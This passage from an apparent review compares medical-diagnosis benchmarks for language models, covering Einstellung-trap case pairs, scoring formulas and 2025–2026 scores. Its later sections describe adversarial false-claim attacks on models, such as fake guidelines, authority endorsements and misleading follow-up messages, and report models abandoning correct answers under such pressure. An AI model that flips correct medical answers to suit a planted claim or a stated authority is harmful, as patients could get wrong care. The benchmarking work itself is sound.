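For *MamaBench*, Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues (2026), who mostly work at HelpMum, a maternal health organisation in Nigeria, had three clinicians write 217 pairs without machine-written edits. The pairs cover pregnancy, childbirth and children's illnesses, and the cases are in the words of a patient or parent. One opens with a ten-day-old baby who was delivered by a traditional birth attendant and is refusing to eat.

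The clinicians changed as few details as they could, and used five kinds of change. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of change | Example | Old diagnosis | New diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different symptom | Bleeding in late pregnancy is painful instead of painless, and the womb is hard | Placenta praevia | Placental abruption |
| Greater severity | A woman with pre-eclampsia has a seizure | Pre-eclampsia | Eclampsia |
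| Different risk factor | A jaundiced newborn is A positive, and the mother is A negative instead of O positive | ABO incompatibility | Rhesus disease |
| Different timing | A new mother has been tearful for four weeks instead of four days | Baby blues | Postnatal depression |
| Additional illness | A woman with pre-eclampsia already had high blood pressure before she was pregnant | Pre-eclampsia | Pre-eclampsia with chronic hypertension |

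MedEinst always replaces one disease with a rival, but a more severe symptom or another illness may only make the diagnosis more specific. A model that answered "pre-eclampsia" to the last example would be partly right. Models answer MamaBench in their own words, so someone has to decide whether a partly right answer counts.

Adewuyi and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to grade the answers. They told it to accept different names for the same condition but to reject answers that left out a detail important for treatment. The 434 cases have 371 different diagnoses, so many of the official answers are probably specific. Some failures may therefore be incomplete answers rather than signs of the Einstellung effect.

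A model that marks answers can also share blind spots with the models it marks, as Adewuyi and colleagues acknowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which comes from the same company as the marker, got the best results. It may be the best model, but a sample of answers marked by clinicians would have made this easier to believe.

The clinicians had a clear advantage over MedEinst's programs because they could start with a case whose diagnosis was clear and choose a change they knew to be decisive. Adewuyi and colleagues report that every case passed several stages of clinical review, but they don't report how often the reviewers agreed or how many pairs they rejected. There is therefore less evidence about the quality of MamaBench's pairs than about the quality of MedEinst's, even if MamaBench's are better.

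| | MedEinst | MamaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 5,383 | 217 |
| Diagnoses | 49, many of them heart and lung diseases | 371, in maternal and child health |
| Source of the cases | Computer-generated patients | Three clinicians |
| Author of the edits | A language model | The same clinicians |
| Check on the pairs | Three judge models, plus four physicians for 1,500 pairs | Clinical review, without published figures |
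| Margin of error for a score of 50% | 1.3 points | 6.7 points |

MedEinst is large enough to compare models precisely and to show which diseases cause the most errors. With MamaBench, a gap of a few points between two models could easily be due to chance. But a larger sample reduces only random error. If the old diagnosis is still reasonable in many of MedEinst's trap cases, its scores will overstate how often models fail.

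Neither group had doctors diagnose the cases without seeing the official answers. If a third of doctors also answered pneumothorax in the trap version of case 100473, it would be hard to call the same answer from a model a reasoning failure.

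## Baseline accuracy, robust accuracy and trap rate: formulas and 2026 scores

A pair of cases has four possible outcomes: the model solves both, solves the control case but repeats that diagnosis on the trap case, solves the control case but makes a different mistake on the trap case, or fails the control case. In the knee cases, a model that answers gout both times has repeated its diagnosis, while one that answers gout and then septic arthritis has made a different mistake. Published scores combine these outcomes differently, which can change which model looks best.

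### The formulas

Baseline accuracy and robust accuracy are shares of all the pairs in a test:

baseline accuracy = pairs with the control case solved / all pairs

robust accuracy = pairs with both cases solved / all pairs

A model can't persist with a correct diagnosis it never made, so the trap rate and the pair failure rate leave out pairs whose control case the model failed:

trap rate = pairs with the control case solved and its diagnosis repeated on the trap case / pairs with the control case solved

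pair failure rate = pairs with the control case solved and the trap case failed in any way / pairs with the control case solved

The pair failure rate also equals 1 − (robust accuracy / baseline accuracy), so readers can calculate it for any test that publishes both scores. Calculating the trap rate requires a separate count of repeated diagnoses.

MedEinst and MamaBench both report a "Bias Trap Rate", but they calculate it differently. In MedEinst, Chen and colleagues count only repeats of the control diagnosis, so their score is a trap rate. In MamaBench, Adewuyi and colleagues use MedEinst's name for the score but count every wrong answer to the trap case, so theirs is a pair failure rate. They define "diagnostic fixation" as repeating the control diagnosis but publish no score for it. GPT-5's 52% on MedEinst and GPT-5.4's 26% on MamaBench therefore can't show that the newer model is less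 easily trapped.

False claims need different formulas because the right answer stays the same. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*, use two:

attack success rate = questions first answered correctly, then wrongly once the claim is added / questions first answered correctly

targeted attack success rate = questions first answered correctly, then with the option the claim supports / questions first answered correctly

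These rates are usually higher than the accuracy losses in tests such as BiasMedQA. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. False claims make 20 of those answers wrong, but 5 of the 20 answers that were originally wrong happen to become correct. Accuracy falls by 15 points, from 80% to 65%, while the attack success rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%. If 16 of the 20 new mistakes match the false claim, the targeted rate is 16 out of 80, or 20%.

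### GPT-5's results on MedEinst

GPT-5 has a baseline accuracy of 54.30%, a robust accuracy of 15.78% and a trap rate of 51.87%. The trap rate applies only to the 54.30% of pairs whose control case GPT-5 solved, so it repeated the old diagnosis in 0.5187 × 54.30% = 28.2% of all pairs. Subtracting these pairs and the 15.78% in which it solved both cases from 54.30% leaves 10.4% in which it solved the control case but made a different mistake on the other case.

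| Outcome for GPT-5 | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|
| Solved both cases | 15.8% |
| Solved the control case, then repeated its diagnosis | 28.2% |
| Solved the control case, then made another mistake | 10.4% |
| Failed the control case | 45.7% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding. GPT-5's pair failure rate is 70.9%, the share of trap cases it failed after solving the matching control case. Almost three-quarters of those failures were repeats.

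In the largest group of pairs, GPT-5 failed the control case. Many of these control cases were near-ties between two diagnoses, so some of the failed answers may be reasonable. These failures don't affect the trap rate, but they cap robust accuracy at 54.3%.

### MedEinst scores

The table covers 13 of the 15 models that Chen and colleagues tested without a remedy. The pair failure rates are calculated from their published table.

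| Model | Baseline accuracy | Robust accuracy | Trap rate | Pair failure rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% | 79.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 47.8% | 12.5% | 47.1% | 73.9% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45.0% | 7.2% | 66.1% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.1% | 11.3% | 54.2% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 11.3% | 46.1% | 73.2% |
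| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% | 70.6% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 40.9% | 11.7% | 53.9% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.5% | 11.4% | 43.3% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% | 70.5% |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 27.7% | 6.2% | 54.2% | 77.7% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 14.9% | 3.2% | 36.7% | 78.6% |
| Llama3-Med42-8B (medical) | 6.5% | 1.2% | 44.0% | 81.7% |

Every model solved both cases in fewer than one in six pairs. Choosing at random between the two diagnoses would give a robust accuracy of 25%, but the models were not told which two diagnoses to choose from. A fairer comparison uses only the trap cases in which the model named one of the two diagnoses and had also solved the control case. GPT-5 chose the old diagnosis in 64% of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 75% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 59%. If the edits work as intended, all three figures should be well below 50%.

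Trap rates also vary by disease. Pneumonia, pericarditis (inflammation around the heart), pulmonary embolism and early HIV infection have high rates in almost every model, while influenza's rate varies widely between models. Chen and colleagues conclude that models have learned misleading associations for some diseases. But if nearly every model keeps the old diagnosis, the edit may also have been too weak to make the new one more likely. The collapsed lung in case 100473, where the intended new diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, could be an example.

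### MamaBench scores

Adewuyi and colleagues tested five models on MamaBench's 217 pairs without a remedy. The margins of error and the last column are calculated from their results. The last column gives the robust accuracy expected if the trap cases were as hard as the control cases and a model's success on one were independent of its success on the other.

| Model | Baseline accuracy | Robust accuracy | Pair failure rate | Expected robust accuracy |
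|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 60.8% | 25.8% (± 6.4) | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.4% | 57.6% | 25.6% (± 6.6) | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.0% | 45.6% | 40.0% (± 7.5) | 58% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 72.4% | 47.0% | 35.0% (± 7.5) | 52% |
| GLM-5 | 54.8% | 27.2% | 50.4% (± 9.0) | 30% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 132 of the 217 pairs and GPT-5.4 solved 125, a difference too small to show which is better. Both clearly did better than GLM-5, which solved 59. The pair failure rate has a wider margin of error for weaker models because they solved fewer control cases; GLM-5 solved only 119.

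Adewuyi and colleagues conclude that baseline accuracy overstates robust accuracy by 16 to 28 points in every model, but their table shows a gap of 30.4 points for Kimi K2.5. Much of the gap would appear even if no model ever wrongly repeated an old diagnosis, because robust accuracy requires two right answers. A model with an 82% chance of solving each of two unrelated cases would solve both only 67% of the time (0.82²). Claude's 60.8% is six points lower, which is within the margin of error, but Kimi's shortfall of 12 points is harder to explain by chance.

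The paper also gives the counts needed to check this for GPT-4o, which answered using five retrieved passages. It solved both cases in 94 pairs, only the control case in 61, only the trap case in 36, and neither in 26. It therefore failed the trap case at nearly the same rate whether it had solved the control case (39.4%) or failed it (41.9%).

This doesn't rule out fixation. A model that knows a lot about newborn jaundice should do well on both cases in a jaundice pair, so success on one should predict success on the other. Fixation could be cancelling out this effect, but the trap cases might also just be difficult, and the pair failure rate is consistent with both explanations. Counting how often models repeated the control diagnosis would help, and the answers needed to do this already exist.

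The shortfall is larger on MedEinst. GPT-5's baseline accuracy is 54.3%, so its robust accuracy would be 29% if the two cases were unrelated and equally hard, but it is only 15.8%. This gap and the large share of repeats are better evidence of fixation than anything in MamaBench's published scores, provided that MedEinst's edits do change the right answer.

### Whether stronger models are more easily trapped

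Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models are more prone to the Einstellung effect, and call this "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness". They say a stronger model has learned the usual diagnosis for a set of symptoms so well that it becomes overconfident and overlooks a finding that points to a different one. They note that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the highest baseline accuracy and trap rates above 50%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a lower baseline accuracy and a trap rate of 43%.

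Claude repeated the old diagnosis about nine percentage points less often than GPT-5, a far larger gap than chance would explain with so many pairs. But after solving a control case, the two models failed the trap case almost equally often, with pair failure rates of 70.9% for GPT-5 and 70.6% for Claude. Claude repeated the old diagnosis less often only because it made other mistakes more often, in 28% of these trap cases compared with 19% for GPT-5. Some of those mistakes may be close to the right answer and others may be worse than the old diagnosis, so it is hard to call Claude more robust.

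A model can therefore lower its trap rate by making more unrelated mistakes. When Llama3-Med42-8B diagnosed the control case correctly, it solved the matching trap case only 18% of the time, but its trap rate is eight points lower than GPT-5's because it so often named a third disease. A model that picked one of the 49 diseases at random for every trap case would have a trap rate of about 2% and a pair failure rate of about 98%.

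Across all 15 models, trap rate tends to rise with baseline accuracy (correlation 0.49), but the correlation drops to 0.26 without the two weakest models. Pair failure rate tends to fall as baseline accuracy rises (correlation −0.42). These correlations are calculated from the published table, and with so few models none of the three is statistically significant. Chen and colleagues report no meaningful correlation between model size and robustness. Their scores support the claim that greater ability doesn't reliably protect a model, but not the stronger claim that it makes a model more vulnerable.

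Within a model family, the larger model can have a lower or higher trap rate. Qwen3-14B has a trap rate of 54%, while the Qwen3 models with 32 and 235 billion parameters both have rates of 43%. For Lingshu, the rate rises from 37% with 7 billion parameters to 54% with 32 billion. Lingshu's pair failure rate hardly changes, however, so the increase comes mostly from repeats replacing unrelated mistakes.

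Each model's trap rate also covers a different set of pairs. GPT-5's covers the roughly 2,900 pairs whose control case it solved, while Llama3-Med42-8B's covers only about 350, which may be unusually easy. A comparison of two models would be fairer if it used only pairs whose control case both solved.

On MamaBench, the two models with the highest baseline accuracy have the lowest pair failure rates, the opposite of what the claim would suggest. But that rate includes every kind of mistake, so it doesn't show whether the stronger models repeated themselves less.

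More direct evidence comes from mARC-QA, the 100 questions written to provoke the Einstellung effect. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on these questions and found that strong reasoning models were misled less often than weaker ones. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest at 75%, compared with 66% for the physicians. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast scored about as well as the physicians. Unlike o1, GPT-5.1 did not assume that blood pressure can be measured on the forehead. It recognised that the measurement was unreliable and based treatment on the patient's clinical condition.

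Shidara and colleagues ran every question 15 times and counted a model as confidently right only if it was correct in clearly more than half of the runs, in practice at least 11. By this standard, Claude Opus 4.1 was confidently right on 11 of the 20 questions that most physicians had missed and confidently wrong on five. Repeated runs make a lucky answer less likely to count, but they don't make up for the small number of questions. The paper gives Claude's score a margin of about one point, which can only reflect variation between runs. For a different set of 100 questions of the same kind, the margin would be closer to eight points.

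Gemini 2.5 Pro matched physicians on mARC-QA but had one of the worst trap rates on MedEinst. The newer models may have been trained on mARC-QA's public questions, which would raise their scores on that test. The tests also differ in difficulty. In mARC-QA, a decisive fact such as a missing brain is meant to rule out the usual answer, while many of MedEinst's edits only make one diagnosis more likely than another. A model could handle the first kind of evidence and still give too little weight to the second.

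Higher accuracy doesn't consistently go with greater resistance to false claims either. In MedMisBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy without a false claim (83.5%) but an attack success rate of 65.0%, while GPT-5.4 was almost as accurate (81.3%) and had an attack success rate of 36.1%. Zhou and colleagues also found that more reasoning made GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly more resistant but made both Gemini models they tested less resistant. Resistance may therefore depend more on how a developer trains its models than on how capable they are.

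### How often answers change by chance

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently on different runs. This affects every rate calculated only on questions the model first answered correctly. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time, the question has a 60% chance of being included, and the model then has a 40% chance of getting it wrong on the next attempt, even without a misleading cue.

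Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) measured this effect in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*. They used R1-14B, a small open model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and asked it MedMisBench questions ten times each without a cue. They then checked how often its other nine answers were wrong on 444 questions where its first answer was correct. For comparison, they added either a false medical claim or a bare statement such as "The correct answer is D", where D is a wrong option.

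| What R1-14B read | Attack success rate | Targeted attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same question, with no cue | 20.5% | 5.2% |
| A false medical claim | 73.9% | 69.4% |
| A bare statement naming a wrong option | 87.6% | 86.0% |

The "attack success rate" was 20.5% even with no attack. The false claims still had a large effect, but an attack success rate of 25% for this model would have been very weak evidence that an attack worked. The targeted rate is much less sensitive to chance because random mistakes spread over several wrong options, and only 5.2% of the repeated answers matched the wrong option that the cue would have named.

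Subtracting the no-cue rate is a reasonable rough correction, but it gives different results for the two measures. For false medical claims, it leaves 53 points for the attack success rate and 64 for the targeted rate. The claims overturned answers that would otherwise have stayed right and also drew many of the random mistakes towards the option they supported.

The 20.5% rate with no cue applies only to R1-14B on these questions. The model answers fewer than half of the study's medical questions correctly, and Linzmayer and Elhadad ran it at a temperature of 0.7, which allows a fair amount of randomness. A stronger model would probably give more consistent answers. GPT-5.4's attack success rate with false medical claims was 19.3% across the whole study, slightly below R1-14B's rate with no cue, but 16.6% of GPT-5.4's originally correct answers changed to the option the claim supported.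 Random mistakes would rarely fall on that option so often. Repeating the test on GPT-5.4 without a cue would show how much of the remainder is due to chance.

In paired cases, random variation in a model's answers can raise the pair failure rate, because the model may solve the control case by luck and then fail the trap case. But it tends to lower the trap rate, because the model repeats its diagnosis less often. A trap rate should therefore be compared with how often the model repeats its diagnosis when given the identical control case again. If a model does so 90% of the time and has a trap rate of 52%, changing the deciding finding changed its diagnosis in about 38% of cases. If it repeated its diagnosis only 55% of the time, the same trap rate would mean that changing the finding had almost no effect.

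Neither MedEinst nor MamaBench includes this comparison. Adewuyi and colleagues report running every model at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness in models that support it. However, Linzmayer and Elhadad found that GPT-5.4 does not support this setting at medium reasoning effort, so in Adewuyi and colleagues' runs it may have used another mode or kept its usual randomness. Running a few hundred control cases several times would take little compute and show how much the randomness matters.

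### ReMedQA: the same question in seven formats

A model's answer can also change with the format of a question. ReMedQA, which Cocchieri and colleagues built from MedQA and two similar sets, gives each question in seven versions:

- the original
- the right option always in position D
- no letters on the options
- Roman numerals instead of letters
- an instruction to pick the three wrong options
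- "None of the provided options" in place of the right option
- no options at all

ReMedQA keeps the patient case word for word, so it doesn't test whether a model can handle a reworded case. It rewrites the final question sentence only in the version without options.

ReMedQA has two main scores. ReAcc is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all seven versions, and ReCon is the share on which it gives the same answer in all seven, right or wrong. ReAcc resembles robust accuracy because a model gets no credit for a question if it misses any version. But the underlying right answer never changes, so a model that always repeats the familiar answer could do very well on ReMedQA and fail every trap case in MedEinst.

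| Model | Mean accuracy over the seven versions | ReAcc | ReCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 58.0% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 45.6% | 50.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.7% | 54.1% | 61.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.0% | 43.4% | 49.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 35.8% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.1% | 8.9% | 17.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b have almost the same mean accuracy, but gpt-oss-120b got all seven versions right on 8.5% more of the questions.

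The version with "None of the provided options" explains most of GPT-5-mini's drop from 84.4% to a ReAcc of 58.0%. The model scored 64.1% on that version and between 81% and 91% on six others, and ReAcc can't exceed a model's lowest score on any version. It is also the version whose equivalence is most doubtful, because models are reluctant to choose "none". The low ReAcc scores therefore don't mean that new labels alone are enough to confuse these models.

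Strict scores also fall quickly by chance. A model with a 95% chance of getting each version right, independently of the others, would get all seven right only 70% of the time (0.95⁷). Cocchieri and colleagues ran each version once and left the reasoning models at their default settings, which allow some randomness. To save money, they also had GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash use little reasoning, which may have made those models less consistent. Asking the original question seven times would show how inconsistent the models are when the format stays the same.

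Larger models were generally more consistent. Medical training did not reliably help. It raised ReAcc from 8.9% to 12.9% for one small Llama model, but lowered it from 14.8% to 11.6% for a Phi model and from 6.3% to 3.3% for a Gemma model.

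## False claims from patients, clinicians and guidelines, 2025–2026

The format changes in ReMedQA add no false information to a question. In practice, a model may also be given false claims. For example, the claim that needle-shaped crystals are a sign of pseudogout could come from a patient who has misread a website, a tired colleague or a badly edited guideline, but the man with the swollen knee would still have gout. From 2025, researchers wrote large numbers of misleading claims and varied their apparent source.

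### Hints and follow-up messages

In *MedOmni-45°*, Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025) added hints to 1,804 multiple-choice questions. They used seven kinds of hint, such as a user's suggestion, a highlighted option or a reference to a clinical guideline, each in two versions that favour different options. Without a hint, the seven models got 78% to 83% of the questions right. The two proprietary models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, scored about 10 percentage points higher on resisting hints than the open models.

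The benchmark's name refers to a graph that plots a model's safety score against its accuracy. The safety score combines resistance to hints with disclosure of their use. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, came closest to the ideal 45° line, at 43.81°. The angle measures only the balance between the two scores, so a model that scored 40% on both would lie exactly on the line.

Guideline hints did the least damage, but this may not show that models resist false guidelines, because Ji and colleagues describe these hints inconsistently. In their list of hints, they describe this kind as suggesting the correct answer, but in their account of the method, they describe every kind as favouring two alternative options. If the guideline hints did suggest the correct answer, a model that had already chosen it had no reason to change.

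*Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (Manczak, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether five models can be misled after they have answered a medical question. The test, MedQA-Followup, uses the 1,273 MedQA test questions and sends a second message after each answer. Some messages only ask the model to check its work, and others report that a person or a computer program favours a wrong option. The most elaborate messages add a passage of medical background that supports the second most likely option. GPT-4.1 wrote these passages and was told to keep them medically accurate and not to contradict the right answer, so they are meant to mislead without being false.

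| Follow-up message | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | MedGemma-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 92.5% | 84.7% |
| Re-read the question and verify the answer | 81.5% | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| Several colleagues first chose a wrong option | 69.0% | 93.0% | 83.2% |
| A senior clinician believes a wrong option | 54.0% | 92.0% | 75.3% |
| An answer checker expects a wrong option | 31.7% | 85.4% | 40.1% |
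| A misleading passage, introduced as "relevant information" | 13.5% | 47.8% | 27.6% |

With the misleading passage, Claude scored well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have chosen the option that the passage supported. GPT-4.1's accuracy barely changed when it was given the senior clinician's opinion, but fell by nearly half when it was given the passage, which made a plausible medical argument.

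Some of Claude's losses come from instability, since its accuracy fell even after messages that didn't suggest an option. It fell by almost 10 points when the message only asked Claude to verify its answer, and by 22 points when the message asked it to remove unsupported assumptions. Manczak and colleagues also ran Claude without its extended reasoning mode.

Manczak and colleagues also repeated BiasMedQA, and its seven misleading sentences lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy only from 92.5% to 92.1% on average. Mekky and colleagues had measured a loss of 6.1 points for the same model. Manczak and colleagues told the models to work step by step, which may explain part of the difference. The smaller loss also suggests that the sentences from 2024 are too easy for some newer models when they can reason in writing.

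### A false line in a hospital note

In February 2026, *The Lancet Digital Health* published a study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York. They explicitly asked models to find medical misinformation in a text. According to a journal commentary that the University of Nebraska Medical Center reposted as *Large language models and misinformation*, the study covered 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. Mount Sinai's own announcement, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives the totals as nine models and more than a million prompts.

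The texts came from three sources, which the trade article *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* describes in most detail. Two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. One altered note advised patients with a bleeding, inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Physicians also picked 140 pieces of misinformation from social media and checked a set of invented cases.

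Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of prompts with discharge notes but 8.9% of those with Reddit posts. GPT-4o was the most robust model, accepting 10.6% of false claims overall, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, accepted more than 60%.

A doctor's style may not fully explain why models accepted more false claims in the notes than in the posts, because the two contained different claims. The social media myths included the use of rectal garlic, which is easier to recognise as nonsense than advice to avoid citrus fruit before a blood test. Models also accepted few of the false claims in the invented cases, although these were clinical texts too. However, Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, said that how a claim is written affects models more than whether it is correct.

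The study's comparison of endorsements is better evidence because the claim stays the same. Models accepted a claim more often when the prompt added that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed it, but acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points when the prompt said that many people supported it. The clinician's endorsement made no material difference to claims from social media, so it seems to help mainly when a claim is already plausible.

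### Building MedMisBench

In June 2026, Zhou and colleagues released MedMisBench, which varies the false claim and its provenance separately. Its 10,932 questions come from five sets: MedMCQA (3,986), MedQA (3,112), the Chinese-language MedJourney (2,197), MedXpertQA (1,544) and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions (93). They made the benchmark in three steps:

1. A language model read each candidate question and decided whether one kind of false claim could plausibly support every wrong option without making any of them right. If not, it rejected the question.
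2. Zhou and colleagues gave each remaining question one of three provenances at random. The claim comes from a patient or relative, from an authority such as a guideline, discharge note or hospital protocol, or from nobody in particular.
3. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one sentence for each option in that voice. The sentence for the right option is true, and the others are false.

This produced 48,889 false claims. The tested model answers the original question and later answers it again with added text. Depending on the version of the test, the added text is either a single false claim that supports one wrong option or the whole set of sentences, including the true one.

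Zhou and colleagues tested seven models. They ran four of them at two levels of reasoning, which makes eleven set-ups.

| Model | Reasoning | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy, one false claim | Attack success rate, one false claim | Accuracy, claims for every option | Attack success rate, claims for every option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 74.9% | 47.8% | 39.6% | 80.4% | 8.0% |
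| GPT-5.4 | Medium | 81.3% | 53.0% | 36.1% | 85.0% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 70.3% | 43.2% | 42.6% | 77.8% | 9.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Medium | 75.6% | 47.5% | 39.9% | 81.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 83.1% | 32.6% | 61.7% | 83.3% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 83.5% | 29.9% | 65.0% | 82.1% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Minimal | 71.0% | 47.4% | 37.5% | 69.4% | 18.9% |
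| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Medium | 77.6% | 37.2% | 54.0% | 70.4% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | | 68.6% | 30.6% | 59.4% | 59.0% | 31.7% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | | 49.7% | 22.2% | 65.1% | 36.7% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | | 47.0% | 27.1% | 65.1% | 49.5% | 41.1% |
| Mean | | 71.1% | 38.0% | 51.5% | 70.5% | 18.7% |

### The effect of one false claim

A single false claim lowered mean accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. Models gave wrong answers to 51.5% of the questions they had first answered correctly (the attack success rate), and for 45.4% they switched to the option that the claim supported (the targeted rate). Nearly nine in ten of the lost answers therefore went to that option, which would rarely happen if the mistakes were random.

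Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly, but a model from the same family had written the claims, which might have made them unusually effective against it. To check this, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite the claims for 600 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate was 63.0% with the rewritten claims and 63.8% with the originals, so the choice of model to write the claims explains almost none of its weakness.

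The proprietary models in MedMisBench came out in February and March 2026. Later models such as GPT-6.1 Sol score higher on MedQA, but MedQA scores are a poor guide to how well a model resists false claims. On the benchmark's MedQA questions, GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning answered 93.2% correctly at baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning answered 90.1% correctly. One false claim then overturned 24.8% of GPT-5.4's correct answers and 63.4% of Gemini's.

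The five kinds of false content had very different effects. The examples below paraphrase claims from the benchmark.

| Kind of false content | Example | Mean attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Invented exception or contraindication | A father believes that the mother's recent vaccination exempts the family from preventive antibiotics | 64.1% |
| Wrong threshold | A hospital protocol requires inhaled nitric oxide whenever a measure of blood oxygen is below 60 | 60.9% |
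| Reversed order or relationship | A sepsis protocol puts an antibiotic before the scan that should confirm the diagnosis | 53.4% |
| Wrong meaning for a finding | A daughter believes that weakness and darkened skin indicate a vitamin deficiency | 50.4% |
| Irrelevant detail | A patient thinks he has a herpes infection of the eye because of a recent blister on his eyelid | 20.9% |

Irrelevant details did by far the least harm. They are also the most similar to the distractor sentences in MedDistractQA, so a model that answers correctly despite irrelevant jokes or remarks about pets could still accept an invented rule. However, the different kinds of claim can't be compared cleanly, because the kind used depends on the question. For example, an invented contraindication only fits a question about treatment.

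### How much the source matters

The source of a claim made an even larger difference. The mean attack success rate was 69.5% for claims attributed to an authority, 65.2% for claims with no source, and 18.5% for claims from patients. The table gives these rates for three of the strongest set-ups.

| Model | Patient | No source | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 6.0% | 55.1% | 47.1% |
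| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium reasoning | 12.1% | 58.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 13.9% | 84.6% | 94.1% |

The source of a false claim matters mainly because attributing the claim to a patient makes it much less misleading. Attributing it to an authority, rather than giving no source, adds only about four points to the harm on average, and it made GPT-5.4 and Claude slightly less likely to be misled.

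Zhou and colleagues largely ruled out the possibility that the questions with patients' claims happened to be easier. They took 600 questions and attributed the claim in each to the two sources it had not originally had. The attack success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro was 87.8% when an authority made the claim and 15.7% when a patient did, close to the rates with the original sources.

Models may have learned that patients are often mistaken about medicine, but the wording could also explain much of the gap. "The patient believes he has an eye infection" can be true even if he has no infection, so a model can accept the sentence and keep its answer. One of the claims with no source states that a contrast dye caused the patient's kidney injury. Exam writers use sentences like this to state the facts of a case, and candidates don't normally question them. A model that accepts the sentence may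 be following exam conventions rather than trusting a source.

### More reasoning helps some models and harms others

More reasoning slightly helped GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resist false claims, but it made both Gemini models easier to mislead. The change was largest in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where the attack success rate rose from 37.5% to 54.0%. Flash-Lite answered more of the original questions correctly when it reasoned for longer, but its accuracy fell by 10 points when a false claim was present.

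With longer reasoning, Flash-Lite's attack success rate rose from 41.7% to 67.7% for claims with no source and from 55.2% to 78.8% for authorities' claims, but stayed at 14% for patients' claims. The model may have used the extra reasoning to apply the stated rule more carefully without checking whether it was correct. The scores alone can't confirm this explanation, but they show that longer reasoning doesn't reliably protect against a false premise.

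### How gains hide losses

When models read a claim for every option, mean accuracy fell only from 71.1% to 70.5%, although they got wrong 18.7% of the questions they had first answered correctly. Accuracy barely changed because the added text also contains a true sentence about the right option, which helps models with questions they had first got wrong.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with medium reasoning first answered 75.6% of the questions correctly. It then lost 6.1% of those correct answers, or 4.6 percentage points, which left 71.0%. Its final accuracy was still higher, at 81.6%, so it must have gained 10.6 points on questions it had first answered incorrectly. Qwen3.6-27B lost 41.1% of its correct answers, or about 19 points, but gained about 22, so its accuracy rose by 2.5 points.

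With the added text, some patients would get a wrong answer where the model would otherwise have given a right one, while other patients would benefit. A hospital that looked only at accuracy might miss this harm.

Qwen's result needs some caution. Its baseline accuracy on the MedQA questions was only 56.9%, surprisingly low for a 2026 model of its size, so the way it was run may have lowered its score. When given a single false claim, it also changed many correct answers to wrong options that the claim did not support. Some of its losses and gains are therefore probably random changes that would occur even if it answered the original question twice.

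Reading several claims at once is also easier in one respect, because the false claims support different options and so conflict with one another, while the sentence for the right option agrees with the facts of the case. When a false claim appears alone, no other claim contradicts it, and the model has to supply the contrary evidence itself. With several claims present, the strongest models kept more than 90% of their correct answers.

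### Whether the right answer survives

A changed answer is a mistake only if the original answer is still the best one. To check whether it was, Zhou and colleagues asked 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers from seven countries to review a sample of the English questions with their false claims. The reviewers had an average of three years' experience after qualifying and completed 89 reviews in total.

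The reviewers confirmed that the added claim left the right answer unchanged in 75 of the 89 items (84.3%). They judged the original question sound in 86.5% of items, but the added claim clearly false or irrelevant in only 73.0%. They had at least some doubt about the other claims, for instance because a claim might be true in some hospitals or for some patients.

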